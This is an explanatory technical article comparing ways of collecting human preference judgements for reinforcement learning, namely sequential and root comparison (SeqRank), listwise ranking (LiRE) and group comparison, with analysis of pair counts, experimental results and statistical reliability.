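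The formula's result is too low because it treats the segment where the first run ends as the start of a new random sequence. That segment is a peak or a trough, so its reward is probably unusually high or low. Rewards have further to fall from a peak, so the next run tends to be longer. Suppose the second of four segments is better than both the first and the third. The fourth is worse than the third in 3/8 of the possible orderings, but the formula uses 1/3. Weisstein notes a similar effect in *Permutation Run* when only rising runs count, with the first run shorter on average than the second.

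In a long sequence, each extra segment adds 2 · (1/2! + 1/3! + 1/4! + …) pairs on average. The sum in brackets is e − 2, so the exact limit is 2(e − 2), or about 1.437 pairs per judgement. Over 100 judgements, this correction adds about four pairs to the paper's figure. Root comparison still ranks first, sequential comparison second and independent comparison last.

### How the averages grow

The table shows the average number of training pairs from one unbroken series of comparisons, using the exact count for sequential comparison.

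| Judgements | Independent | Sequential | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.83 |
| 9 | 9 | 12.4 | 14.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 143 | 192 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,436 | 1,987 |

Sequential comparison gains little from longer sequences because runs are short. If k segments form a rising run, the next one extends it only if it is better than all k, which has a probability of 1/(k + 1), or 1/3 after two segments and 1/4 after three. Among 1,000 segments, we expect about 2.8 unbroken stretches of six but only 0.4 of seven. Godbole proves that the longest run grows very slowly, roughly as log n / log log n, where n is the number of segments.

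A root challenger has similar odds of winning, since it has to be better than every segment before it. But when it loses, the tree keeps all the earlier results, which can still yield extra pairs when a later challenger wins. When a sequential run breaks, the next one starts from two segments.

Hwang and colleagues count the pairs separately for each batch of judgements that the program collects between two updates of the reward model. Small batches reduce the advantage of root comparison. With root comparison, 1,000 judgements would give on average about 1,987 pairs in a single series, 1,916 in ten batches of 100, and 1,596 in 100 batches of ten.

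### Best and worst cases

At best, N judgements determine all N(N + 1)/2 possible pairs among the N + 1 segments. That is 45 pairs for nine judgements and 5,050 for 100. Sequential comparison achieves this if the segments arrive in order, from worst to best or from best to worst. Root comparison achieves it if they arrive from worst to best, except that the first two can come in either order. With ten segments in random order, each method has about a one in 1.8 million chance of determining every pair.

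At worst, both methods give N pairs, the same as independent comparison. This happens in sequential comparison when the rewards alternately rise and fall, and in root comparison when the best segment is one of the first two, because no later challenger can then win. Canfield and Wilf count 2,770 alternating orderings among the 40,320 orderings of eight items, or 7%, while the best of eight segments is among the first two 25% of the time. So although root comparison gives more pairs on average, with eight segments it is also more likely to give no extra pairs.

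Hwang and colleagues also prove that, across many batches, the number of pairs per judgement will with high probability be at least half its long-run average. They put this lower bound at 0.696 for sequential comparison and 1 for root comparison. The bound is of no practical use, because every judgement produces at least the pair that was asked about, so the number can never fall below 1.

### What happens when ties are allowed

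*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced LiRE, repeats the 1.392 figure in its theoretical comparison. In that paper's tests, however, SeqRank produced about 2.2 pairs per judgement. Those tests allowed ties, which probably explain most of the difference. If A ties with B and B with C, the program infers that A ties with C. If A beats B and B ties with C, it infers that A beats C. A tie therefore extends a run, and three ties in a row give six training pairs from three judgements. The 2.2 figure depends on how often the judge calls a tie, so it doesn't contradict the 1.437 figure, which is calculated assuming no ties.

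Inferring ties also assumes that if segments A and B are equal, and B and C are equal, then A and C are equal. This can fail with the scripted judge in these tests, which labels two segments equal if their rewards differ by less than 12.5. If A, B and C have rewards of 0, 10 and 20, the judge would label A and B equal, and B and C equal, but would prefer C to A. The inferred tie between A and C would then be false, even though the judge labeled the other two pairs correctly.

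### Fewer segments for the same number of judgements

Comparing in sequence produces extra pairs, but the judge sees fewer different segments. With 100 judgements, independent comparison covers 200 segments, and either form of SeqRank covers 101. The LiRE paper calls the number of segments per judgement "sample diversity". It is 2 for independent comparison and about 1 for SeqRank.

Root comparison also uses a few segments very often. In the worked example, segment 8 is in six of the nine judgements and nine of the 26 training pairs, while segment 3 is in one judgement and three training pairs. The reward model gets many comparisons with a few good segments and very few between weak ones. If the agent's experience contains many different kinds of movement, the 99 segments that SeqRank leaves out could contain states that appear in none of the segments it uses.

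Reusing a segment gives the judge less to watch. After the first question, SeqRank shows only one unfamiliar segment at a time, and in root comparison the familiar one often stays the same for many questions in a row. A judge comparing independent pairs can forget each pair after answering, so Hwang and colleagues overstate the mental burden when they argue in their slides that a person must remember 2N trajectories to give N preferences.

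## Did sequential comparison help robots and the people judging them?

Hwang and colleagues tested whether SeqRank's extra training pairs improved the agent's behavior on 11 simulated tasks and a real robot arm, and asked 35 people to act as judges. Root comparison beat independent comparison in every test. Sequential comparison improved on independent comparison by much less, and on some tasks not at all. The judges liked root comparison best, but their preference doesn't show how much time it would save them.

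### Eleven simulated tasks

Five of the tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite and involve walking, running or hopping. The other six are robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. A scripted judge answered every question without errors or ties. All the agents learned with *Meta-Reward-Net* (2022), an algorithm that adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's estimates of future reward fit the judgements. The methods differed only in their choice of questions and their inferred pairs.

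Hwang and colleagues ran each method ten times per task, with a different random seed each time. The table gives the average final result and the standard deviation across runs. The first five rows show reward, and the last six show the percentage of successful attempts. The "true reward" column shows results for agents that learned from the task's real reward formula.

| Task | Judgements | True reward | Independent | Sequential | Root |
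|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 400 | 957 | 863 ± 85 | 884 ± 72 | 908 ± 66 |
| Cheetah Run | 200 | 887 | 690 ± 93 | 716 ± 117 | 739 ± 101 |
| Quadruped Walk | 1,000 | 843 | 354 ± 184 | 480 ± 235 | 729 ± 274 |
| Humanoid Walk | 40,000 | 273 | 114 ± 81 | 141 ± 34 | 164 ± 72 |
| Hopper Hop | 4,000 | 274 | 26 ± 37 | 37 ± 60 | 100 ± 71 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 99 | 96 ± 8 | 97 ± 4 | 98 ± 6 |
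| Door Open | 10,000 | 100 | 78 ± 41 | 77 ± 41 | 98 ± 5 |
| Drawer Open | 20,000 | 100 | 65 ± 42 | 72 ± 45 | 90 ± 32 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 89 | 68 ± 35 | 56 ± 48 | 88 ± 31 |
| Window Open | 1,000 | 100 | 56 ± 45 | 66 ± 37 | 71 ± 41 |
| Hammer | 10,000 | 92 | 31 ± 25 | 31 ± 35 | 49 ± 41 |

Hwang and colleagues report that root comparison improved on independent comparison by an average of 29.0% on the five locomotion tasks, while sequential comparison improved on it by 10.3%. On the arm tasks, the gains were 25.0% for root comparison and 1.2% for sequential comparison.

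These percentages are ratios of summed scores. The five locomotion rewards add up to 2,047 for independent comparison and 2,640 for root comparison, which is 29.0% more. Quadruped Walk accounts for 375 of the extra 593 points, or 63%. Without it, the gain would be 12.9%. Root comparison nearly quadrupled the reward on Hopper Hop, but this hardly affects the total because all the rewards on that task are small.

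A fairer average would first divide each result by the reward earned by the agent trained on the true reward. By that measure, independent comparison reached 52% of that agent's reward, sequential comparison 59% and root comparison 72%. The advantage of root comparison therefore doesn't depend on the choice of average. The arm tasks all use the same scale, so they don't need this adjustment. Their average success rate was 65.7% with independent comparison, 66.5% with sequential and 82.1% with root.

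Sequential comparison did worse than independent comparison on Sweep Into, with 55.7% success against 68.4%, and was behind by less than a percentage point on Door Open and Hammer. It had about 1.4 times as many training pairs on each of these tasks, so the extra pairs evidently helped little. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have generalised poorly from these pairs to new segments.

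### How much could be luck?

The standard deviations on the arm tasks are large because a run tends either to master the task or to fail completely. Nine runs with 99.9% success and one with none would give root comparison's 89.9 ± 31.6 on Drawer Open. Independent comparison's result on Door Open looks like two failures in ten runs. A 20-point gap between two methods can therefore result from a couple of failed runs.

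Root comparison probably helped in these experiments, but the evidence that sequential comparison helped is weak. Root comparison had a higher average than independent comparison on all 11 tasks, which would happen about once in 2,000 times if the two methods were equally good. Individually, only Quadruped Walk and Hopper Hop show a difference between the two that would pass an ordinary significance test. Sequential comparison had a higher average than independent comparison on eight of the 11 tasks, and luck alone would produce a result at least that good 11% of the time.

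It is less clear why root comparison helped. It infers more pairs, but it also keeps including the best segments in its comparisons, so the reward model learns more about good behaviour. The experiments compare complete methods and can't separate these effects. Training a reward model on only the pairs that were directly compared under root comparison would show how much the inferred pairs add.

The results also don't show how many judgements SeqRank saves, because Hwang and colleagues used a single budget on most tasks. They tried several budgets only on Quadruped Walk, from 100 to 4,000 judgements. Both forms of SeqRank improved as the budget grew, and the agent trained with root comparison eventually beat the one trained on the true reward. They suggest this is because a learned reward can guide the agent at more steps than the true reward does.

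Some budgets require far more judgements than a person could supply. At four seconds each, the 40,000 judgements for Humanoid Walk would take 44 hours, and a full set of ten runs would take 440. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* likewise criticizes some earlier methods for needing more answers than anyone could plausibly give.

Hwang and colleagues compared SeqRank with PEBBLE and Meta-Reward-Net but not with SURF, which crops clips and guesses labels. On Window Open, SURF succeeded nearly every time with 400 judgements in its own tests, while SeqRank's root comparison succeeded 71% of the time with 1,000. This doesn't prove that SURF is better, because the two sets of experiments used different learning algorithms, but a direct test is worth running. The methods could also be combined, since a program can crop the clips in inferred pairs as easily as those in pairs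 the judge was asked about.

### A real arm, and few repeat tests

Hwang and colleagues also trained a UR-5, an industrial robot arm, to move a block from a random starting point to a target. At each step the agent moved the arm a fixed distance in one of eight directions. It trained for 20,000 steps in a simulator and then 3,000 on the real arm. The researchers reset the reward model before the real-world stage, so it had to learn from the new judgements.

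| Method | Judgements | Success | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 800 | 34.4% | 75.8% |
| Sequential | 800 | 41.0% | 80.9% |
| Root | 800 | 50.5% | 84.9% |

The accuracy figures are useful because they measure the reward model directly. A better reward model should produce a better agent, and here the methods ranked the same on both. But the results have no standard deviations, and two runs of the same method can differ a lot, as they did on the simulated arm tasks. Even with root comparison, the arm failed about half the time.

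No other research group appears to have repeated the root-comparison experiments. *PB²* (2025) tests preference methods on locomotion tasks from the same suite and compares its own method with PEBBLE, RIME and three others, but not with SeqRank. The only outside test is in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, where another group at the same university re-tested the sequential version on fixed datasets.

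### Thirty-five human judges

In the human study, participants taught the simulated cheetah to run as fast as it could. Five people trained it from scratch with 200 judgements. The other 30 used 20 judgements to fine-tune a policy and a reward model that had already learned from a scripted judge.

When people did the judging and training started from scratch, root comparison beat independent comparison by 47.7% and sequential comparison beat it by 38.6%. With the scripted judge, which also gave 200 judgements on Cheetah Run, the gains were only 7.1% and 3.7%. One possible reason is that people find SeqRank's questions easier and so make fewer mistakes, whereas the scripted judge never makes any.

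Chance is another possible reason for the 47.7% difference. People differ in care and taste, so the agents they trained could vary much more than those in the scripted test. If they varied only as much, the difference between two five-run averages would typically be off by about 9%, and 47.7% would be too large to put down to luck. The test also had only five people. Even if all five had trained a better agent with root comparison, that could be luck, because if the two methods were equally good, all five results would still favor the same method once in 16 times.

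The 20-judgement sessions are weak evidence about learning from people, because the models had already learned the task from a program. They are more useful for showing how judging feels. Participants rated each method from one to five, with higher scores meaning more satisfaction and less stress. Independent comparison averaged 2.20, sequential comparison 3.00 and root comparison 3.93. Participants said it was convenient to compare new clips with their favourite so far.

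An average of 3.93 can't come from 35 whole-number ratings, because a total of 137 points would give 3.91 and 138 would give 3.94. It can come from 30 ratings, so the scores probably cover only the people who fine-tuned. At four seconds a judgement, they would have spent little more than a minute on each method. Their scores are reasonable evidence of a first impression, but not of whether people would still prefer root comparison after an hour.

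Hwang and colleagues report that all three differences in satisfaction were significant, with an average p-value of 0.035. A common correction for three comparisons requires each p-value to be below 0.017. Since the average is above that threshold, at least one of the differences must fail the correction. The difference between root and independent comparison, 1.73 points, is the largest and probably the most reliable.

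### What does a judgement cost?

SeqRank halves the number of different clips, but whether this reduces the time a developer has to pay for depends on how people watch them. If two clips play side by side, leaving out a familiar one saves no time. If they play one after the other, a judge who remembers the familiar clip can skip it. With 1.5-second clips, 100 independent judgements then take five minutes of watching, while 100 SeqRank judgements take about two and a half. The saving would be greater for items that take minutes to watch or read.

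Skipping a clip strains memory more in sequential comparison, because the judge has seen the defender only once, in the previous question. In root comparison, the same defender stays for around 20 questions on average, so the judge gets to know it well.

Questions also tend to be easier with root comparison. If the segments' rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two random segments differ by a third on average, while a random segment differs from the best of 100 by almost a half. Larger differences are easier to see, which may be part of why participants found the method convenient.

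However, easy, repetitive questions can make people careless. In a series of 100 questions, a careful judge chooses the defender about 96 times, so a supervisor might not notice a bored judge who chose it every time. The first segment would then stay the defender, and because the program drew it at random, about half the answers would be wrong on average. With independent pairs, someone who always clicked the left would be wrong just as often but much easier to catch.

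Root-comparison trees can also take longer to label, because only one person at a time can work on a tree. At four seconds each, 1,000 judgements take one person 67 minutes, whereas ten people sharing 1,000 independent pairs can finish in under seven minutes.

The simplest solution is to give each person a separate tree. This also avoids combining one person's preference for A over B with another's for B over C. Like using small batches, this loses many inferred pairs only if each person makes very few judgements.

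### Judging whole groups at once

Another way to get more from a person's time is to ask about more than two clips at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that clusters similar clips on a circular chart. The user picks two groups, moves or removes any clips that don't fit, and says which group is better. The program then samples pairs with one clip from each group and labels them all with that answer.

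If one group has eight clips and the other five, the program makes eight training pairs, enough to include every clip at least once. It could make 40, one for each possible combination. Kompatscher and colleagues tried using every combination, but the agents often got stuck with mediocre behaviour, which the researchers attributed to the reward model overfitting.

The researchers tested the tool with ten people who had at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning. Each person taught a one-legged robot to hop forward, judging its behaviour for 21 minutes with the group tool and 21 minutes with ordinary pairwise comparison. They balanced which tool came first so that practice wouldn't favour either. The group tool produced 86.7% more training pairs on average, and 10.8% of its labels were wrong according to the task's true reward, compared with 12.8% for pairwise comparison.

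This is a better measure of human effort than the number of judgements, because people spent the same amount of time on both tools. But the 86.7% counts training pairs, many of which the user never compared directly. The agents' average reward was 1,043 with the group tool and 648 with pairwise comparison, but the difference was not statistically significant. The group tool produced the better agent in seven of the ten cases. If each tool were equally likely to produce the better agent, the group tool would win at least seven of ten cases 17% of the time. Participants rated the group tool as more efficient but harder to use, and one who did well with both tools called it "more cognitively demanding".

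Kompatscher and colleagues also ran simulations on six tasks. When a program chose the groups, group comparison produced about three times as many training pairs as pairwise comparison. But when the researchers limited both methods to the same number of pairs, group comparison did significantly worse, so a pair drawn from two groups was less useful for training than one the simulated judge had compared directly.

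Results were better when the simulated judge chose the groups itself to cover the whole range from bad behaviour to good. With no limit on pairs, agents trained this way scored 69% higher than those trained by pairwise comparison. With equal numbers of pairs, they still scored higher, but not significantly. The judge had an unrealistic advantage because it chose groups by their true rewards, which a person could only estimate by watching.

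In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) used group comparison to adapt a household robot to its owner. They first trained a simulated robot to follow any mixture of five goals, such as finding an object quickly or avoiding collisions. The judgements then had to determine only five weights, one for each goal, such as a high weight on safety when a child is asleep. In each question, a person compared two groups of trajectories, each produced with a different set of weights.

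Hwang, Weihs and colleagues report that group comparison was 17.8% more effective than pairwise comparison. They showed people trajectories made for different situations and asked which suited a given situation better. People chose the intended trajectory 65.0% of the time when the weights came from group comparison and 55.2% when they came from pairwise comparison, a difference of 9.8 percentage points, or 17.8% in relative terms. The researchers don't state how many people took part, so it is hard to know how reliable the result is.

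Group comparison needed 25 judgements and pairwise comparison needed 50, but the judge had to watch 100 trajectories either way, because each group judgement compared two groups of two. Ten judgements on groups of five also required watching 100 trajectories, and the result was lower, at 58.8%.

In a separate test, the researchers compared the estimated weights with weights chosen by experts, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Group comparison scored 0.935 after 25 judgements, while pairwise comparison scored 0.358 after 50 and needed 500 to reach 0.897. Part of this apparently enormous reduction in answers and viewing may come from how the program fitted the weights rather than from the questions. The pairwise estimates were as uneven as five weights can be, which suggests that all the weight was on a single goal.

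A judge can also rank several items instead of choosing between two. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), the reward model learned as much from 25 questions that asked for a ranking of three options as from 25 that asked for the best of five. The two kinds of question can yield similar amounts of information, because the first has six possible answers and the second has five. A choice between two clips has only two possible answers, so counting each response as one judgement hides a large difference in how much information the person provides.

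More information per answer doesn't guarantee a better agent. Lee, Yi and Oh, in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that earlier mathematical guarantees for rankings didn't improve with longer lists, and sometimes got worse. Experimental results are also mixed. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, acted as the judge. Lists of three led to 74% success at opening a drawer, compared with 89% for pairs, while lists of five led to 54% success at closing a door, compared with 39% for pairs. Each method had five runs, and results varied widely between runs, so neither comparison is conclusive.

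## When is it worth building a full ranking?

SeqRank leaves many pairs undecided. In the worked example of ten segments, root comparison settled 26 of the 45 possible pairs. LiRE settles all of them by having the judge compare each segment more times. In its inventors' tests on fixed datasets, agents trained with LiRE did much better than agents trained with sequential comparison on the same number of judgements, although part of the gain came from a separate change to the reward model. However, the judge sees fewer different segments, and LiRE has done poorly in some tests by other researchers.

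### Finding a segment's place

Choi, Jung and colleagues describe the method in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. The program keeps a list of segments from worst to best and adds new ones like this:

1. It draws a new segment at random, and the judge compares it with the middle of the list.
2. If the new segment wins, the search continues in the better half of the list. If it loses, the search continues in the worse half. The judge compares it with the middle of that half, and so on.
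3. If the judge calls a tie, the new segment joins the other one in a group and the search ends. If there are no ties, it ends when only one gap is left, and the new segment goes there.

Once the list is finished, every pair of segments in it becomes a training pair. The label favours the segment from the better group, or is a tie if both come from the same group.

Computer scientists call this binary insertion. The tenth segment could go in any of ten places in a list of nine, and each judgement rules out about half of the remaining places, so it needs at most four judgements. Adding up the worst case for every segment gives 25 judgements for a list of ten. The ten segments in the earlier example would take 24.

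The table shows how many judgements a full ranking needs when there are no ties. Its last column gives the average number of pairs that root comparison would produce from the same number of judgements.

| Segments ranked | Judgements, at most | Training pairs | Pairs per judgement | Pairs from root comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 1.2 | 7 |
| 10 | 25 | 45 | 1.8 | 44 |
| 28 | 109 | 378 | 3.5 | 209 |
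| 100 | 573 | 4,950 | 8.6 | 1,134 |

A full ranking produces more pairs than root comparison only after about 25 judgements. Even then, the pairs come from fewer segments, because 25 judgements cover 10 segments in a full ranking and 26 in root comparison.

Allowing ties lets the same number of judgements rank many more segments. Without ties, 100 judgements would rank about 28 segments on average. In Choi and colleagues' tests of LiRE, 100 judgements ranked about 47, because the segments formed only about nine groups. Placing a segment among nine groups takes at most four judgements, however many segments the groups contain. Forty-seven segments make about 1,100 pairs, which explains the reported 11.3 pairs per judgement, against SeqRank's 2.2. But LiRE used 0.47 segments per judgement, less than half as many as SeqRank.

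The number of ties depends on how finely the judge distinguishes segments. When the researchers doubled the scripted judge's threshold for a tie, from 12.5 to 25, LiRE did about as well as independent comparison on one button-pressing task. Yet a coarser judge makes fewer groups and shorter searches, which should yield more pairs per judgement. This is another reason not to treat the number of pairs per judgement as a measure of how much the agent will learn.

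### How an order can suggest strength

Choi and colleagues argue that a ranked list captures "second-order preference", meaning how strongly one item is preferred to another. An ordinary judgement doesn't record this.

Suppose a list contains five segments and the reward model initially scores them equally. Each training pair pushes the winner's score up by 0.5 and the loser's down by 0.5. The best segment wins all four of its pairs, for a total push of +2. The second-best wins three and loses one, for +1. The others get 0, −1 and −2. With independent comparison, every segment appears in one pair and gets +0.5 or −0.5, so a mediocre segment compared with a terrible one gets the same push as the best segment in the dataset.

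A ranked list contains only the order of the segments. Segments with rewards of 1, 2 and 10 produce the same list as segments with rewards of 1, 9 and 10. We can tell from the order that the best segment beats the worst by more than it beats the middle one, but not whether the middle one is nearly as good as the best.

The judge could state the strength of a preference directly, for example by choosing between "slightly better" and "much better". Choi and colleagues avoid this because detailed answers take more work. Such answers may not help to find the order either. *When Less Is More* (2025) proves that, under one model of how people answer, counting wins recovers the order of two items more reliably than adding up graded answers. In this model the grade doesn't depend on how far apart the items are, so it only adds noise. The result wouldn't apply to judges whose grades do reflect that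 distance.

### One long list or several short ones

As a list grows, each new segment takes more judgements to place. Choi and colleagues therefore start a new list after every 100 judgements so that they can include more segments. Without ties, 500 judgements would rank about 95 segments in a single list or 140 in five lists. The single list would give 4,465 training pairs and the five lists only 1,890, because the program can't pair segments from different lists.

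They tested several list lengths on two simulated robot-arm tasks, with 500 judgements in total. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

| Judgements per list | Button Press Topdown | Lever Pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 70 |
| 2 | 59 | 70 |
| 10 | 54 | 70 |
| 20 | 65 | 93 |
| 50 | 71 | 93 |
| 100 | 67 | 96 |
| 500 | 78 | 99 |

The single long list did best on both tasks, so these results don't support the limit of 100. But the standard deviations were as high as 19 points, so the advantage over lists of 100 could be luck. A practical benefit of shorter lists is that several people can each build one at the same time, as with root-comparison trees.

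### Datasets on which a wrong reward fails

LiRE is an offline method, meaning the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try out actions. Offline learning algorithms discourage actions that are rare in the recordings. If most of the recorded behaviour is good, an agent can do well by staying close to it, even with a wrong reward. This happens on D4RL, a popular set of benchmark recordings, so a high score there is poor evidence that a reward model is good.

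Choi and colleagues made new datasets for this reason. They trained agents on eight Meta-World arm tasks using the true reward, stopped when the agents were succeeding about half the time, and kept recordings of the training. They then checked whether offline agents needed the right reward to succeed. On Box Close, in which the arm puts a lid on a box, agents succeeded 93% of the time with the true reward and less than 1% with a reward of zero everywhere. The difference was smaller on two other tasks, where agents with zero reward still succeeded about a quarter of the time.

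A scripted judge then compared segments of 25 steps. LiRE's average success rate over the eight tasks was 74.8% with 500 judgements and 82.9% with 1,000, compared with 61.8% and 67.5% for sequential comparison. Choi and colleagues didn't test root comparison, the form of SeqRank that clearly performed better in its inventors' experiments.

LiRE also did better on three walking and hopping tasks. On Walker-walk with 500 judgements, it reached a reward of 822, compared with 699 for sequential comparison and 677 for independent comparison. An agent trained with the true reward reached 840.

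### The other half of LiRE

LiRE doesn't only rank segments. It also changes the formula that turns scores into probabilities. The usual Bradley-Terry formula compares the exponentials of two scores, whereas LiRE compares the scores themselves:

P(A preferred to B) = a / (a + b)

Choi and colleagues call this a linear score function. The scores must be positive, so the reward model gives each step a reward between 0 and 2.

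If A scores 30 and B scores 10, the linear formula gives A a 75% chance of winning, while the exponential formula makes it practically certain. For a 99% chance, A needs a lead of only 4.6 points under the exponential formula, but 99 times B's score under the linear one. A reward model fitting clear-cut answers must therefore spread its scores much more widely with the linear formula.

The linear formula spreads scores out most among good segments. Suppose three segments have scores of 1, 2 and 3 under the exponential formula. To give the same probabilities, the linear formula needs scores in the proportions 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. The best two are much further apart than the worst two, which may help an agent choose the best behaviour instead of an adequate one.

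The next table shows the effect of each change separately. It gives success rates with 500 judgements, averaged over six runs, and includes agents with a reward of zero for comparison.

| Task | Zero reward | Independent, exponential | Ranking, exponential | Independent, linear | Sequential, linear | Ranking, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press Topdown | 12 | 10 | 13 | 37 | 55 | 67 |
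| Button Press Topdown Wall | 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 24 | 79 |
| Box Close | 1 | 10 | 23 | 11 | 47 | 52 |
| Dial Turn | 16 | 50 | 66 | 77 | 60 | 79 |
| Sweep | 0 | 80 | 83 | 78 | 86 | 78 |
| Sweep Into | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 49 | 49 |
| Drawer Open | 26 | 98 | 99 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Lever Pull | 1 | 51 | 58 | 70 | 74 | 96 |
| Mean | 10 | 40 | 46 | 54 | 62 | 75 |

On average, ranking alone added 5 points, the linear function alone added 13, and the two together added 34. The combined gain also exceeded the sum of the separate gains on Box Close, where ranking alone raised success from 10% to 23%, the linear function alone raised it to 11%, and the two together raised it to 52%.

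When both methods used the exponential function, sequential comparison averaged 50% and ranking averaged 46%. Most of this difference came from Lever Pull, and the two methods scored almost the same on the other seven tasks. With the linear function, more than half of LiRE's lead over sequential comparison came from the version of the button task with a wall in the way.

The standard method, independent comparison with the exponential function, did no better on both button tasks and Sweep Into than having no reward at all (the zero-reward column), even after 500 correct judgements.

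### Longer training narrows the gap

The reward model trained for 300 passes over its training pairs, updating after each batch of up to 512 pairs. With independent comparison, 500 judgements fit in one batch, so 300 passes would normally mean 300 updates. LiRE got over 5,000 pairs from 500 judgements, which would mean more than 3,000 updates. Some of LiRE's advantage may therefore come from training the reward model for longer.

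Choi and colleagues also tried 5,000 passes. The average over the eight tasks rose from 40% to 57% for independent comparison with the exponential function, with no extra judgements. It rose to 75% for ranking with the exponential function and to 81% for ranking with the linear function.

With long training, ranking seems to matter more and the linear function less. Most of the last six points come from the button task with the wall, but the paper's result for that task is identical to its result for the task without the wall, so one may be a copying error. The 18-point gain from ranking is more convincing, but LiRE again had about ten times as many updates. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of updates.

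The results suggest that LiRE needs fewer judgements than independent comparison. With the linear function and 300 passes, LiRE averaged 66% with 200 judgements, while independent comparison averaged 54% with 500. Choi and colleagues also report that LiRE with 200 judgements beats independent comparison with 1,000, but in that comparison only LiRE uses the linear function.

### Where ranking did not lead

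On Sweep, LiRE succeeded 78% of the time with 500 judgements and 76% with 1,000, while sequential comparison improved from 86% to 94%. The ranked list itself probably didn't cause LiRE's weaker results, because success rose to over 99% when Choi and colleagues trained the reward model on the whole list instead of on pairs.

To do this, they gave each segment a target score based on its place in the list, with equal steps between groups. They then trained the model to reproduce each segment's chance of coming first among ten. This method treats neighbouring groups as equally far apart, although the judge never said they were. It did worse than training on pairs for most tasks, and the average with 500 judgements fell from 75% to 67%.

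*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* also compares the two ways of learning from a list, using a vision-language model to rank three to five images at a time. To learn from full rankings, the paper uses the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as choosing the best item, then the best of those left, and so on. With two items, this is the same as the Bradley-Terry model. The paper made nine matched comparisons between this method and training on pairs from the same kind of lists. The largest difference was 26% success against 7% at pressing a button, but none of the differences was significant after correction for the number of tests.

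Building a full ranking takes fewer queries when the judge can rank several items in one answer. Binary insertion needs up to eight judgements to rank five segments, whereas a vision-language model can return the ranking in one call.

### One human judge and an outside test

In the test with human judgements, one of LiRE's inventors answered 200 questions for each method, all on the Button Press Topdown task. With the exponential function, the success rate was 38% for independent comparison, 41% for sequential comparison and 78% for LiRE. With the linear function, the rates were 43%, 74% and 91%, respectively.

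Here ranking helped a lot even without the linear function. But all the answers came from one person on one task, an author who probably knew which method each set of questions was for. The test shows that LiRE can work with human answers, but not how well it would work with answers from people who have no stake in it.

Yang and colleagues tested LiRE against four other established offline methods, using 2,000 scripted judgements per task. The table gives LiRE's average reward for each kind of body, alongside the best result among the other four methods.

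| Body | LiRE | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 276 |
| Walker | 233 | 254 |
| Quadruped | 379 | 631 |
| Point mass | 102 | 338 |

The recordings came from agents that earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar states, not for doing a task, so they probably contained varied behaviour. LiRE's small number of segments could be a serious weakness on such data, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Two of the other methods also chose their questions actively, including the one that did best on three of the four bodies.

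Yang and colleagues also used existing human judgements. On two versions of a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, LiRE scored 5 and 14, while a method called DPPO scored 76 and 75. They attribute LiRE's low scores to its reliance on repeated segments. LiRE can't build a list if each segment in a dataset appears in only one judgement. On the LiRE project's own human judgements of Button Press Topdown, LiRE did better than DPPO, with 70% success against 50%.

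### What sorting theory guarantees

LiRE's sorting method, binary insertion, is already close to the best possible. Jamieson and Nowak (2011) explain in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* that a yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information, so it can at best halve the number of orders that remain possible. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, so no method can guarantee finding the right one in fewer than 22 answers. Binary insertion needs at most 25. For 100 items, the minimum is 525 answers and binary insertion needs at most 573.

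Building a full ranking with even fewer comparisons requires an extra assumption. Jamieson and Nowak assume that each item has a known position in space and that the judge prefers items nearer to some ideal point. Suppose 100 cups of tea differ only in sweetness, and we know how sweet each one is. The judge's whole ranking then depends on one unknown, the sweetness they like best. Only 4,951 orders are possible, so 13 well-chosen comparisons could be enough to find the right one.

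With more dimensions, the number of answers needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions times the logarithm of the number of items. Jamieson and Nowak's program takes the items in random order and requests a comparison only if the earlier answers and the known positions don't already determine the result. In simulations with 100 items and no errors, it never requested more than twice the theoretical minimum number of comparisons.

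Real preferences are less orderly. Jamieson and Nowak used human ratings of how similar 100 sounds were to place the sounds on a two-dimensional map. They then ran a version of the program that allows for errors, which queried about 14.5% of the pairs and got 31% of all pairs wrong. The map was inconsistent with 23% of the human answers, so most of the error came from assuming that two dimensions were enough.

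A reward model makes a similar assumption, because it gives similar scores to segments with similar states and actions. If it generalises well, it can predict most of a ranking from the order of only some of the pairs. If it generalises badly, training it on a perfect ranking of 47 segments won't much improve its scores for the thousands of others in the dataset.

Sorting can also help when some answers are wrong. Maystre and Grossglauser (2015), in *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning*, studied Quicksort, which picks an item at random, divides the others into better and worse, and repeats this within each part. They assumed answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and the items' scores are spread fairly evenly. Under these assumptions, the average item's distance from its correct place after one sort stays roughly constant as the list gets longer. No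 method that asks about each pair at most once can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

For larger budgets, they recommend sorting the items repeatedly. Unlike LiRE, the program then discards the sorted lists and fits the scores only to the pairs that the judge compared. In a simulation based on 6,120 animated images, sorting this way with a related method, Mergesort, needed about half as many comparisons as random pairs to reach the same accuracy. Sorting helped because it selected better pairs for the judge to compare, not because it added inferred pairs, and this may be part of why LiRE works too.

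Adaptive questions aren't always better. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) compares a different adaptive ranking method with counting each item's wins. With 8 to 256 comparisons on two datasets, the two methods were almost equally accurate, and counting wins was faster because the comparisons could run in parallel.

### When less than a full order is enough

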